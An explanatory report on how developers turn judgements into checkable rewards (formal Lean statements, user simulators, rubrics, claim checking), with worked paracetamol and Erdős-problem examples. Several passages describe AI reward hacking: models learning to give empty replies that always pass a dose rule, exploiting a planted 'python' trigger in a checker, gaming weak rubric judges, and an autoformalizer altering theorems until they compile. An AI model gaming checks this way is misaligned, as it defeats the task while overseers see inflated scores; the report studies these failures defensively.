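# Turning judgement tasks into checkable ones: formal statements, simulators, rubrics and claim-by-claim checking

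## What does it mean to turn a judgement into something checkable?

Turning a judgement into something checkable means replacing a person's verdict on a piece of work with a test that a machine can run. People need such tests because much of what they ask of AI systems has no answer key. A mathematician can judge whether a proof settles the intended question, and a doctor can judge whether medical advice is good, but reading the output takes time, and two doctors may disagree.

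Developers commonly use four methods to replace a judgement with something checkable. They can write the requirement in a formal language, so that a program can check whether an output meets it. They can build a simulator and measure what happens inside it. They can break the judgement into a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader marks as met or not met. Or they can split a text into single factual claims and verify each one. Much of the demand for these methods comes from the way developers now train language models, the programs behind chatbots.

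### How a reward trains a language model

A language model produces text a piece at a time, and each possible next piece has a probability. Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, changes those probabilities. For each question, the model generates several answers, and a grader gives each one a number, called the reward. An update then makes the high-scoring answers more probable and the low-scoring ones less probable. Nobody has to show the model a good answer, because the grades determine how the probabilities change.

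One widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, scores each answer against the others to the same question by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If one answer out of four earns a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful answer scores about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. If all four earn the same reward, they all score zero and the question has no effect on training. The calculation uses only the rewards, not the reasons they were given. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, conclude that the method therefore amplifies whatever the check accepts, including wrong answers.

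In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second network trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, notes that such networks can reward incidental features like length and formatting. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces this network with an automatic check. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the basic form, in which the reward is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it does not. For a mathematics problem, the check compares the final answer with a key; for a programming problem, it runs the code against tests. Gupta and Joshi trace the name to the training recipe of a model family called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They attribute its appeal to a reward that takes little compute, needs no human annotation, and has been widely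 assumed to be hard to game.

The time and expense of grading matter so much because training requires so many grades. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 20,000 medical prompts and sampled 16 answers to each. One pass through the data yields about 320,000 answers to grade. A doctor who spent two minutes on each would need more than five working years.

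An LLM judge is a language model that grades outputs, with or without a rubric. It can grade anything, but if it replaces the doctor and gives one overall mark, it automates the judgement without making it checkable. Its marks also have known flaws. Wolfe lists a preference for longer answers and for the judge's own outputs, among others, and Gupta and Joshi cite work in which LLM judges approved a response that consisted of a single colon.

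### Goal, surrogate, conversion, checker

This report uses four terms. The **goal** is what the people who set the task want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The **surrogate** is the formal statement, simulated outcome, rubric or list of claims that stands in for the goal and can be checked. The **conversion** is the step that replaces a judgement about the goal with a check against the surrogate. The **checker**, which much of the literature calls a "verifier", applies the surrogate to an output. It can be a proof checker, an ordinary program, a simulator or an LLM judge.

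Even a mathematics quiz involves turning a judgement into something checkable. The goal might be that the model can solve the problem, the surrogate is that its last line matches the answer key, and the checker is a few lines of code that compare the two. Gupta and Joshi point out that accepting a correct final answer as enough is itself a choice. If the goal includes sound reasoning, this check will wrongly pass a faulty derivation that ends in the right number.

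### One question, four conversions

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol they can give their seven-month-old son, who weighs 8 kg and has a temperature of 38.6°C. The goal is to keep the boy safe and reasonably comfortable, which means the right dose if he needs one and a doctor if his condition calls for one. A paediatrician could read the chatbot's reply and judge it. Formal statements, simulators, rubrics and claim-by-claim checking each replace the paediatrician with another way to check the reply.

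*A formal rule.* *Paracetamol*, Perth Children's Hospital's staff guide, sets the ordinary oral dose from four weeks of age at 15 mg per kilogram every four to six hours, with a maximum of 60 mg per kilogram a day. If *w* is the child's weight in kilograms, and *d* and *D* are the single dose and the day's total in milligrams, the rule accepts an answer when *d* ≤ 15*w* and *D* ≤ 60*w*. At 8 kg the limits are 120 mg a dose and 480 mg a day. British infant liquid contains 120 mg in 5 ml, so the boy may have 5 ml up to four times a day. The Irish health service's dosing chart, *Weight-based Dosing of Paracetamol in Children* (HSE, 2024), gives the same 5 ml. A program can check this instantly without medical knowledge. The rule covers only the amount, and not, for example, whether the child should be at home at all. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026)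 treats such checks as one-sided, meaning that a failure is evidence of a mistake, but a pass shows only that none of the listed mistakes turned up.

In a simulator, a second language model plays the parent. Its instructions contain a fact that it should mention only if the chatbot asks, for instance that the boy's nappies have been nearly dry since morning. The conversation scores 1 if the simulated parent ends up with a permitted dose and decides to ring 111, the British health service's advice line. The NHS's *High temperature (fever) in children* recommends that call for a child with signs of dehydration. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes a system of this kind for medical chatbots that sort patients by urgency, with simulated patients drawn from real conversations in Kenya, South Africa and India. The simulator leaves out the real parent, who may be exhausted, write in a second language or not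 know that nappies matter. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people do customer-service tasks in which a model normally plays the customer, and found the simulated customers too cooperative and too quick to supply complete information. A simulated parent with that habit would mention the nappies unprompted, so a chatbot that never asked about them would pass.

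The choice of outcome needs care too. NICE, which writes England's clinical guidelines, tells clinicians not to rely on a fall in temperature after the medicine to separate serious from non-serious illness, even though it seems an ideal thing to measure.

A rubric lists what a good reply contains. One based on NHS advice might award points for a dose of at most 5 ml with at least four hours between doses, for naming the signs that call for an ambulance (a stiff neck, difficulty breathing, a rash that does not fade under a glass), and for mentioning dehydration. It might deduct points for suggesting aspirin, which the NHS rules out for children under 16. An LLM judge marks each item, and a weighted sum of the marks gives the reward. HealthBench, a test that Gunjal and colleagues use, applies physician-written rubrics to 5,000 clinical conversations. A rubric leaves out whatever its writers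 did not think to list, and usually how the items fit together, such as whether the urgent sentence comes first.

In *claim-by-claim checking*, a program splits the reply into atomic claims, which each carry one piece of information, such as "infant liquid contains 120 mg in 5 ml", "a child can have four doses in 24 hours" or "aspirin is unsuitable". The checker compares each claim with a trusted source. This method misses omissions, because every claim in a reply can be true even if the reply never mentions warning signs such as a stiff neck or dry nappies.

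### Two places where the error can sit

The dose rule can accept dangerous advice, as a different baby shows. She is ten weeks old, weighs 5 kg and has a temperature of 38.2°C, and the chatbot recommends 60 mg of paracetamol. The rule allows her up to 75 mg, so the checker applies it correctly and accepts the answer. Yet the NHS tells parents to ring 111 if a baby under three months has a temperature of 38°C or higher. NICE places such babies in its high-risk group and advises, for telephone assessments, that a clinician see them face to face within two hours. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2021), in *Acetaminophen Dosing Tables for Fever and Pain in Children*, advises against giving the medicine before 12 weeks unless a paediatrician says so, because a baby with a fever at that age needs an examination first.

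This is a **surrogate error**. The surrogate differs from the goal, so even a perfect checker rewards the wrong thing. Here it produces a **false acceptance**, a pass for an output that should fail. Surrogate errors can also produce a **false rejection**, a fail for an output that should pass. The NHS's *Paracetamol for children (Calpol)* sets doses by age and gives every child from 6 to 23 months 5 ml, or 120 mg. For an eight-month-old who weighs 7 kg, that is about 17 mg per kilogram. The weight rule allows this child at most 105 mg (4.4 ml on the Irish chart), so it rejects the NHS's own advice. The HSE warns on the chart that its figures may differ from those on the packet. Claim-by-claim checking has the same problem, because "this child can have 5 ml" is true according to one official source and false according to the other.

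A **checker error** is a different fault, in which the checker misapplies a surrogate that may itself be good. Suppose the chatbot recommends 5 ml of the liquid for children over six. That dose contains 250 mg, more than twice the limit for the 8 kg boy, but the program accepts it because it assumes the infant strength. Or suppose the chatbot writes "five millilitres", and the program rejects this correct answer because it searches only for digits. Small failures like these are common in practice. One audit that Gupta and Joshi cite rewrote correct mathematical answers in equivalent forms and ran them through four configurations of widely used checkers. The share accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, depending on the configuration.

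Checker errors and faults in the criteria need different remedies. A more careful program will read "five millilitres", and a better LLM judge will make fewer mistakes in applying a rubric, but no improvement to the checker will make a dose limit protect a ten-week-old. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measure the two problems separately. They detect checker error by having stronger judges regrade the same answers against the same rubric, and faults in the rubric by comparing strong judges' assessments with and without it.

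Repairing a surrogate usually means turning another judgement into a check, which requires new choices. For the ten-week-old, the obvious repair is to add a check on how urgently the reply tells the parent to seek help. *AcuityBench* (2026) uses an LLM judge to assign each reply one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now, but somebody still has to decide which level is right. The criteria in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) call for emergency referral for any infant under three months with a fever. The NHS advises calling 111, so a reply that repeated its advice word for word could fail a check based on those criteria.

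### Why a good measure can make a bad reward

The dose rule is useful for measurement despite its gaps. Applying it to a thousand replies from ordinary chatbots will identify the overdoses. Most of the remaining replies will name a sensible dose, because the chatbots were trying to answer the question and had never been exposed to the rule.

A model trained with this rule as its only reward can satisfy it by naming no dose. "Ask your pharmacist" can never exceed 15 mg per kilogram, so it always earns a 1, while replies that give a figure sometimes earn a 0. Each round of training therefore makes the empty reply more probable. The model doesn't need to intend to cheat; it only has to produce such a reply now and then for training to reinforce it. Researchers call this **reward hacking**, which means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the goal.

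A checker's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how it will work as a reward. Gupta and Joshi compare two experiments. In one, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and the model still reached 72% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. In the other, Egashira and colleagues planted a single fault in a checker for arithmetic problems, so that including the word "python" in a response could earn the reward whatever the answer. By the end, only 0.6% of the model's first attempts were correct, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. A model can learn to exploit a fault with a reliable trigger, but random errors give it no pattern to learn. Reliability seems to be essential, since the model did not learn to use a planted trigger that worked only half the time.

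Training also changes the model's answers, so a checker's accuracy beforehand is measured on answers the model will soon stop giving. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, to grade medical answers against rubrics. On answers from the untrained model, it agreed with the majority verdict of three much stronger judges on 82.9% of criteria, which many people would accept for a benchmark. When they trained the model using GPT-4o-mini's grades as the reward, that reward rose steeply, while the reward the stronger judges would have given improved much less and levelled off.

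## How is a mathematical statement put into a formal language, and does the result mean the same?

Mathematicians can use a proof assistant, a program that verifies a proof down to its smallest steps and is far more reliable than an LLM judge. It works only on statements in a formal language, so someone has to translate the theorem first. This translation is the conversion, and the resulting formal statement is the surrogate. Because the checker is so reliable, the main risk is a surrogate error.

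### What Lean checks

Much recent work on AI and mathematics uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which users write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Mathlib, a community-maintained library, supplies definitions of standard concepts such as compact sets, continuous functions and groups, so users don't have to write their own.

Lean first expands the user's text into a fully explicit form, using small programs called tactics to construct the steps of a proof. A core program called the kernel then checks the expanded proof against the rules of logic. Because of this check, it doesn't matter where the proof came from, even if a language model found it after many failed attempts. As a contributor to a Lean community (2025) forum thread pointed out, users only need to be certain about the definitions and the theorem statement.

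A user who has no proof yet can write the word `sorry` in its place, and Lean will accept the file with a warning. A separate command lists everything a proof assumes, which exposes any `sorry` in the results it relies on. The Lean manual recommends a stricter tool called comparator for proofs that might be deliberately misleading, and it includes unreviewed AI output in that category. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. The tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, checks it again outside, and confirms that it proves that statement. According to the manual, users must still assume, among other things, that Lean's own code is sound and that the person made no mistake in the trusted statement.

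A formal statement may not mean what its name suggests. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who believe they have proved something, warns that anyone can write a complicated statement unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis, call it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it. Mathlib's maintainers have checked its versions of several famous conjectures. For anything else, the guide requires a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim.

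### One theorem, three formal statements

The extreme value theorem is a staple of first-year analysis: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, compare three ways of putting this sentence into Lean. A faithful version looks like this:

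```lean
theorem extreme_value (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (compact : IsCompact K) (nonempty : K.Nonempty)
    (continuous : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  sorry
```

The brackets introduce a set *K* of real numbers, a function *f* and three hypotheses. The line beginning with ∃ is the conclusion that *K* contains a point *x* such that *f*(*y*) is at most *f*(*x*) for every *y* in *K*.

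Without the hypothesis that *K* is nonempty, the file still compiles, meaning that Lean recognises every name and the parts fit together. But the statement is now false. The empty set is compact, and every function is continuous on it because it has no point at which continuity could fail, but the conclusion requires a point in *K*. The English sentence doesn't contain the word "nonempty" either. Mathematicians assume that *K* is nonempty, so a word-for-word translation produces a false statement.

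A different error, swapping the quantifiers "there is" and "for every", makes the statement trivial. The conclusion becomes "for every *y* in *K* there is an *x* in *K* with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*)". This holds for every function on every set, continuous or not, because *x* may depend on *y* and we can take *x* = *y*. Lean will accept a one-line proof of it under the name `extreme_value`, although it is not the extreme value theorem.

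In training, a model could never earn the reward if "nonempty" were missing, however well it understood the theorem, whereas swapped quantifiers would let it earn the reward for proving something trivial. People are likely to notice the missing hypothesis, because every attempt at a proof fails. In *MathlibLemma* (2026), experts tried to prove a sample of machine-generated statements that models had failed to prove. The experts failed on 22%, and the most common fault in those was a missing hypothesis, such as non-emptiness. Swapped quantifiers are harder to notice, because a proof of the trivial statement counts as a success, just as a proof of the real theorem would.

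### How an autoformalizer works

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical language into a formal language. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) built a translating agent from components common in this field. It translates only statements and leaves the proofs as the placeholder `sorry`. The agent can choose the order of its steps, but a run goes roughly as follows.

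1. A general-purpose language model, GPT-5.2, reads the textbook statement. It can ask Herald, a model trained to translate into Lean, for a first draft.
2. It looks up names in Mathlib. In one logged run it tried several possible names for a constant polynomial, then expressed the idea through the polynomial's degree.
3. It writes a file that imports Mathlib and contains a single theorem.
4. Lean compiles the file and returns any error messages, and the model revises the file and tries again.
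5. The run ends at the first successful compilation, or after 24 steps. The model can also declare success itself, unless its latest compilation failed.

The instructions tell the model to make sure the meaning is right before it finishes, but the program enforces only compilation.

### How often a compiling statement means something else

Zhang and colleagues tested this agent and seven models that translated in one attempt on 227 statements from four university textbooks, covering analysis, topology and algebra. They accepted a translation if it compiled and if two LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness, which is whether the formal statement means what the original was intended to mean.

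For every system, more translations compiled than the judges accepted, with gaps from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. The agent had the widest gap. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, and the judges accepted 57.7%. A narrow gap does not mean the translations are good, though. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the narrowest, but fewer than 30% of its translations compiled.

To check whether the judges had been too strict, three human reviewers, working blind, examined all 67 of the agent's translations that had compiled but that the judges had rejected. A majority of the reviewers found 54 of them wrong and 13 faithful. Real mistranslation therefore accounts for at least 23.8 of the 29.5 points.

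One of the 54 concerns the textbook statement that a nonempty set of real square matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. The agent translated this almost symbol by symbol. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every hypothesis without containing the identity, so the formal statement is false. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

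Much of the gap between the agent's compiling and faithful translations came from its access to Lean's error messages. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 compiling translations, of which the judges accepted 45. With error messages alone, it produced 203, of which they accepted 127. Faithful translations nearly tripled, but compiling translations that failed the faithfulness test rose from 9 to 76. This resembles reward hacking, although the model wasn't being trained. A run ends at the first successful compilation, so a repair that changes the theorem works as well as one that preserves it. Across the versions of the agent with error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of results from runs of one or two steps and 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24. Harder statements presumably also take more steps, so repeated repair can't explain the whole drop.

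Mohammad and Sheikh report a pilot in which 19% of one autoformalizer's translations of graduate-level analysis showed what they call semantic drift, where the formal statement compiles but has a different meaning. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a workshop paper that describes the pilot only briefly. The paper's abstract and results table also give different figures for how much drift compilation alone can catch (41.2% and 11.4%). The 19% figure is still plausible, because the 54 confirmed errors in Zhang and colleagues' experiment make up 27% of the agent's translations that compiled.

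Established benchmarks have this problem too. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F, a widely used collection of competition problems. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) notes that people were still finding new errors in miniF2F four years after its release.

### Checking the meaning by machine

One way to check a formal statement is to translate it back into English. One model translates the Lean code, and another compares the result with the source. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes such a check for formulas from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, an online reference work. The pipeline first hides the comments in the code so that the translating model can't repeat what they say the code was supposed to mean. It also has an LLM judge inspect the Lean directly, and it adds a numerical check and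 a check for vacuous statements, whose hypotheses nothing can satisfy.

*Beyond LLM Judge* claims that translating a formal statement back into English guarantees that it is accurate. The extreme value theorem is a counterexample, because the version without "nonempty" translates into natural English as the textbook sentence, word for word. Mohammad and Sheikh tested how well different methods catch errors planted in formal statements. At a false alarm rate of 3% on faithful statements, translating back caught 58.9% of the errors, and an LLM judge that compared the English with the Lean directly caught 63.3%.

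Models can also correct errors in the text they translate. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, altered single numbers, symbols or steps in written proofs and asked seven systems to translate the results into Lean. If a proof derives 2*x* = 14 and the altered copy has 2*x* = 16, a faithful translation keeps the 16. The systems often restored the original content instead. This would hide mistakes from anyone using Lean to check a written proof. A model that did the same when translating a formal statement back into English could hide an error in that statement.

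**LLM judges.** Zhang and colleagues tested their two-judge rule on translations by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic. The rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases (91.5%). That is a good result compared with the agreement between pairs of reviewers, which ranged from 76% to 91%. The judges erred mostly by rejecting correct translations. Across the audits, people confirmed about 96% of the acceptances but only 77% to 81% of the rejections.

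That weakness matters more as translators improve. GPT-5.2 graded one-attempt translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It accepted 83% of the statements for each model and rejected 54 compiling translations in all. A review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol classed only four of those 54 as translation errors. Opus was partly reviewing its own work, which is a reason for caution, but some of the evidence doesn't depend on the review. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 gave different grades to two translations that Lean later proved equivalent.

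A judge that works well on weak translators can be mostly wrong when it rejects the work of a strong one, because few of the strong one's translations are unfaithful. Suppose a judge misjudges 10% of faithful translations and 10% of unfaithful ones. If 300 out of 1,000 compiling translations are unfaithful, it rejects 270 of those along with 70 good ones, so most rejections are correct. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of them along with 99 good ones. According to the review, many of GPT-5.2's mistaken rejections were of correct but unusual formulations. A model trained on its grades might learn to write the formulations GPT-5.2 tends to accept rather than learn to translate faithfully.

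Lean can compare two formal statements without a grader's opinion by proving that each implies the other. But this requires a formal statement that somebody already trusts. Two statements can also be logically equivalent without meaning the same thing. The faithful extreme value theorem and the version with swapped quantifiers are both true, so Lean can "derive" either one from the other by proving it without using the premise. The tool BEq reduces this problem by limiting the proof search and requiring each proof to use its premise.

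Zhang and colleagues used BEq to compare 40 translations that an expert had confirmed with other accepted translations of the same statements. BEq proved 113 of 183 pairs equivalent. It found no proof for the other 70, which leaves them unresolved, since the statements may differ or the proof may just be hard to find.

Mohammad and Sheikh try to do without a trusted translation. A language model reads the English and proposes other statements that should follow from the theorem, or that shouldn't. Lean then tests whether the formal version matches these predictions. Their best configuration caught 89.6% of the planted errors. The method still relies on judgement, because a model makes the predictions from the English text.

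In one of Mohammad and Sheikh's own cases, their method passed a translation that turned a true theorem into a false one. The theorem is that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. That is, if a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two different elements to the same one. The translation replaced groups with monoids, which are like groups except that their elements need not have inverses. A separate test of theirs flagged the mismatch, but they treat it as a difference of convention. A counterexample to the monoid version is the map that adds the two members of a pair of natural numbers, which sends only (0, 0) to 0 but sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1.

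**Aligning the texts piece by piece.** Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, require the evaluator to link each phrase of the source to the Lean code that expresses it and mark each link as faithful or not. The evaluator must also mark phrases that have no counterpart. In the extreme value theorem, "compact" would link to `IsCompact K`. If the translation left out the nonempty condition, the evaluator would mark that condition as having no counterpart in the code.

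Four specialists spent about eight person-months annotating 460 statements in this way, producing 4,982 links to compare with a model's answers. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models at finding defects, judged whether statements were faithful with an average accuracy of 93.1% across faithful and unfaithful ones. It was much worse at locating the defects. It found every defect in 34.3% of the faulty statements, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more, so repairing only what it pointed out would usually leave at least one defect in place.

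### What the text leaves undecided

Feng and colleagues work with whole theories because a sentence in a textbook depends on earlier pages. Their example is a linear algebra book that states early on that **F** stands for either the real or the complex numbers. The benchmark ProofNet included a translation of a later exercise that covered only the complex numbers, a fault nobody could have found from the exercise alone. That translation served as the reference answer until experts on another project judged it unfaithful.

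Feng and colleagues tested whether models detect when such information is missing. They took 146 statements and removed the surrounding text and any stated assumptions. Annotators judged 85 of the stripped statements undecidable, because reasonable readings led to opposite verdicts. GPT-6 Astra identified only 28.2% of these as undecidable, and no other model did better. But when given the missing context, Astra judged both readings correctly in 96.9% of cases. It can compare a translation with a stated meaning, but when the meaning is left open, it usually assumes one and gives a definite verdict.

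One example of an undecidable statement is an exercise that asks for a proof that a strictly upper triangular *n* × *n* matrix, one with zeros on and below the diagonal, gives zero when raised to the *n*th power. The Lean version covers only matrices of real numbers. It is faithful if the author meant real numbers, but too narrow for the source, Serge Lang's *Algebra*, which allows entries from any commutative ring, a much wider class of number systems. Astra recognised this case as undecidable.

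It missed a similar one about isosceles triangles. The Lean statement requires two equal sides, so it includes equilateral triangles, which Euclid's definition excludes. The annotators applied his definition and marked the translation unfaithful, although any proof of the more general statement would also prove his theorem. The difference counts as an error if the translation is meant to record Euclid's text, but it hardly matters if the aim is only to know that his theorem is true.

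Expert review is the usual fallback, but it can miss mistakes. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months putting the main theorems of 50 papers from this leading journal into Lean by hand. Mathematicians experienced in Lean then reviewed every statement in depth. The team next had two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, search for mistakes, and checked their reports. The models had found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations, all of which had passed human review. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) also found AI systems useful for detecting such errors, including in formal versions of Paul Erdős's open problems.

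The audit found that in seven more papers the published theorem itself was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One such theorem, published in one of the most selective journals in mathematics, gives an upper bound that contains the logarithm of a certain size. When that size is 1, the logarithm is zero, and the bound fails because the quantity it limits is always positive. This is the same kind of omission as the "nonempty" problem.

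By 2 October 2026, outside teams had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 statements. Those 40 can't be false in the way that the version without "nonempty" is, but they could still be easier than the theorems they replace, so someone still has to compare the two. Larger collections need constant correction. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, many of them open problems, has merged 511 fixes for mistranslations.

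Some ambiguities remained that neither the mathematicians nor the models could resolve from the text. A paper may refer to "the Fourier transform" or "a solution" of a differential equation without specifying which of several standard definitions it uses, because specialists would know. When the intended statement was unclear, Browning and colleagues asked the papers' authors. Their acknowledgements thank twelve mathematicians for answering questions about their work.

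## What have machine-checked answers to open mathematical problems shown about getting the question right?

When Browning and colleagues couldn't tell which statement a paper's authors intended, they asked them. That isn't possible with Paul Erdős, who died in 1996 and left hundreds of unanswered questions. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on erdosproblems.com. Erdős worded some of them unclearly, and according to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. AI systems have begun to answer these questions with proofs that pass Lean's checks, so any mistake is now more likely to be in the question than in the proof.

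### Erdős problem 124

Problem 124 is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. Take the bases 3, 4 and 7 and list the powers of each: 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, then 1, 4, 16, 64, then 1, 7, 49, 343. If a sum may use each entry at most once, can such sums produce every sufficiently large whole number? Erdős asked this about any set of bases *d*₁, *d*₂, … that are all at least 3 and satisfy

1/(*d*₁ − 1) + 1/(*d*₂ − 1) + … ≥ 1.

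The bases 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, Harmonic's system, which found a proof within hours and wrote it in Lean. The answer is yes, by a known result called Brown's criterion. If a list of numbers in increasing order starts with 1, and each later entry is at most one more than the sum of all the entries before it, then every whole number is a sum of entries from the list. Let *a* be any entry greater than 1 in the combined list of powers. For each base *d*, the powers of *d* smaller than *a* add up to at least (*a* − 1)/(*d* − 1). By the inequality above, adding these totals over all the bases gives at least *a* − 1, so the list meets the criterion.

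This argument depends on including the 1s. Erdős and three co-authors first posed the problem in a 1996 paper, where they left out the smallest powers, starting with the 1s. The list for 3, 4 and 7 then starts with 3, so Brown's criterion no longer applies. Erdős repeated the problem in two collections in 1997 but omitted this condition, and Aristotle solved the version without it.

Mathematicians resolved this within hours in Nguyễn's forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent Lean user, suspected a fault in the formal statement and wanted someone who knew Erdős's problems to check it before anyone celebrated. Bloom replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source. But he put its difficulty at the level of a mathematics competition and thought the proof had no bearing on the harder version. He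 also wondered, as pure speculation, whether Erdős had known the easy argument and had written the problem down wrongly in 1997. He noted, though, that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the argument, which suggests that its authors had overlooked it.

A perfect test of faithfulness would have passed this formal statement, because it matched what Erdős wrote in 1997. If he meant the harder question, the surrogate error was there before anyone formalized the problem in Lean. The ease of the proof was a better warning. When a problem that has been open for decades turns out to have a proof of only a few lines, either nobody had tried it or its wording is wrong. Bloom had listed this one on his site without trying to solve it.

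### Nine statements, four problems

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a larger experiment in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in FormalConjectures. Alexeev's blog post *Formalization of Erdős problems* explains that this collection generally holds statements without solutions. The agent resolved nine of the 353.

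Those nine statements came from seven problems, because the collection often divides a problem into parts or includes weaker and stronger variants. The agent unambiguously resolved four of the seven. It settled two of the three parts of a fifth problem and only a variant of a sixth, though Erdős had also posed that variant. Both of those problems remain open.

The answer to the seventh, problem 741, depends on what "density" means. The question is whether, if the sums of two members of a set of whole numbers have positive density, the set can always be split into two parts so that the sums within each part do too. Density is the share of whole numbers up to some limit that belong to a set, as that limit grows forever. This share doesn't always settle on one value. For example, one in nine of the numbers up to 999 begins with the digit 1, but more than half of those up to 1,999 do, and the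 share keeps swinging between these levels as the limit grows. Mathematicians therefore use three notions of density, and each gives problem 741 a different status.

| Reading of "positive density" | What the share must do | Status of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Exact density | Settle at a value above zero | The agent proved that the answer is no |
| Upper density | Keep returning to some fixed level above zero | The agent proved that the answer is yes |
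| Lower density | Eventually stay above some fixed level above zero | Open |

Bloom's website now marks the problem as solved. A Lean statement has to use one of these readings, and no proof can show which one Erdős had in mind.

### Choosing the questions in advance

Bloom had criticised the use of his website to measure AI progress, because its problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. He and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research organisation, then built a benchmark whose questions are fixed before any model attempts them. FrontierMath Erdős, released in September 2026, contains 68 conjectures that were open that August. Bloom picked them from 652 open problems, taking only those whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Where Erdős's wording could be read in several ways, he chose the reading that best captured the spirit of the problem, which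 was usually the hardest.

Fifty of the Lean statements come from FormalConjectures, and an autoformalization pipeline produced the other 18. Bloom checked each of the 18 against the original problem. For the 50, he selected one version when the collection had several, but Adamczewski and Bloom don't report a similar check, although volunteers keep finding mistranslations in FormalConjectures. Such mistakes would matter more here than in most training, because a model can succeed by proving or disproving a conjecture. A missing hypothesis such as "nonempty" usually makes a statement impossible to prove, but here the model could get credit for an easy disproof.

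Some questions also have to be turned into true-or-false statements to fit the benchmark. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark includes three conjectures, one for each candidate. A model that disproved "exactly 5" would get credit for resolving a conjecture, but the problem would still be open.

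**What Comparator checks.** The model writes its proof in an isolated environment with no internet access, and only its Lean source code leaves that environment. Comparator, the strict proof-checking tool from the previous section, accepts the code on three conditions:

- The theorem must be identical to the trusted copy, and so must every definition that the theorem depends on. Otherwise a model could redefine "prime" and prove something trivial about the new meaning.
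- The proof may assume only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out `sorry` and any attempt to assume the result.
- Lean's kernel must accept the whole proof when Comparator runs it again from the beginning. This defeats code that switches off the kernel's checks during compilation.

As with any use of Comparator, users still have to trust the checking software and the statements themselves, here all 68 of them.

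Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of the benchmark's 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five, including a disproof of a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931. Altogether, the attempts cost more than $220,000 in computing. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

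Bloom has written explanations of Astra's five solutions. He treats the solutions as answers to the real problems, so none of them seems to answer a different question, as happened with problem 124. That is encouraging, but his explanations are provisional, and five is a small sample.

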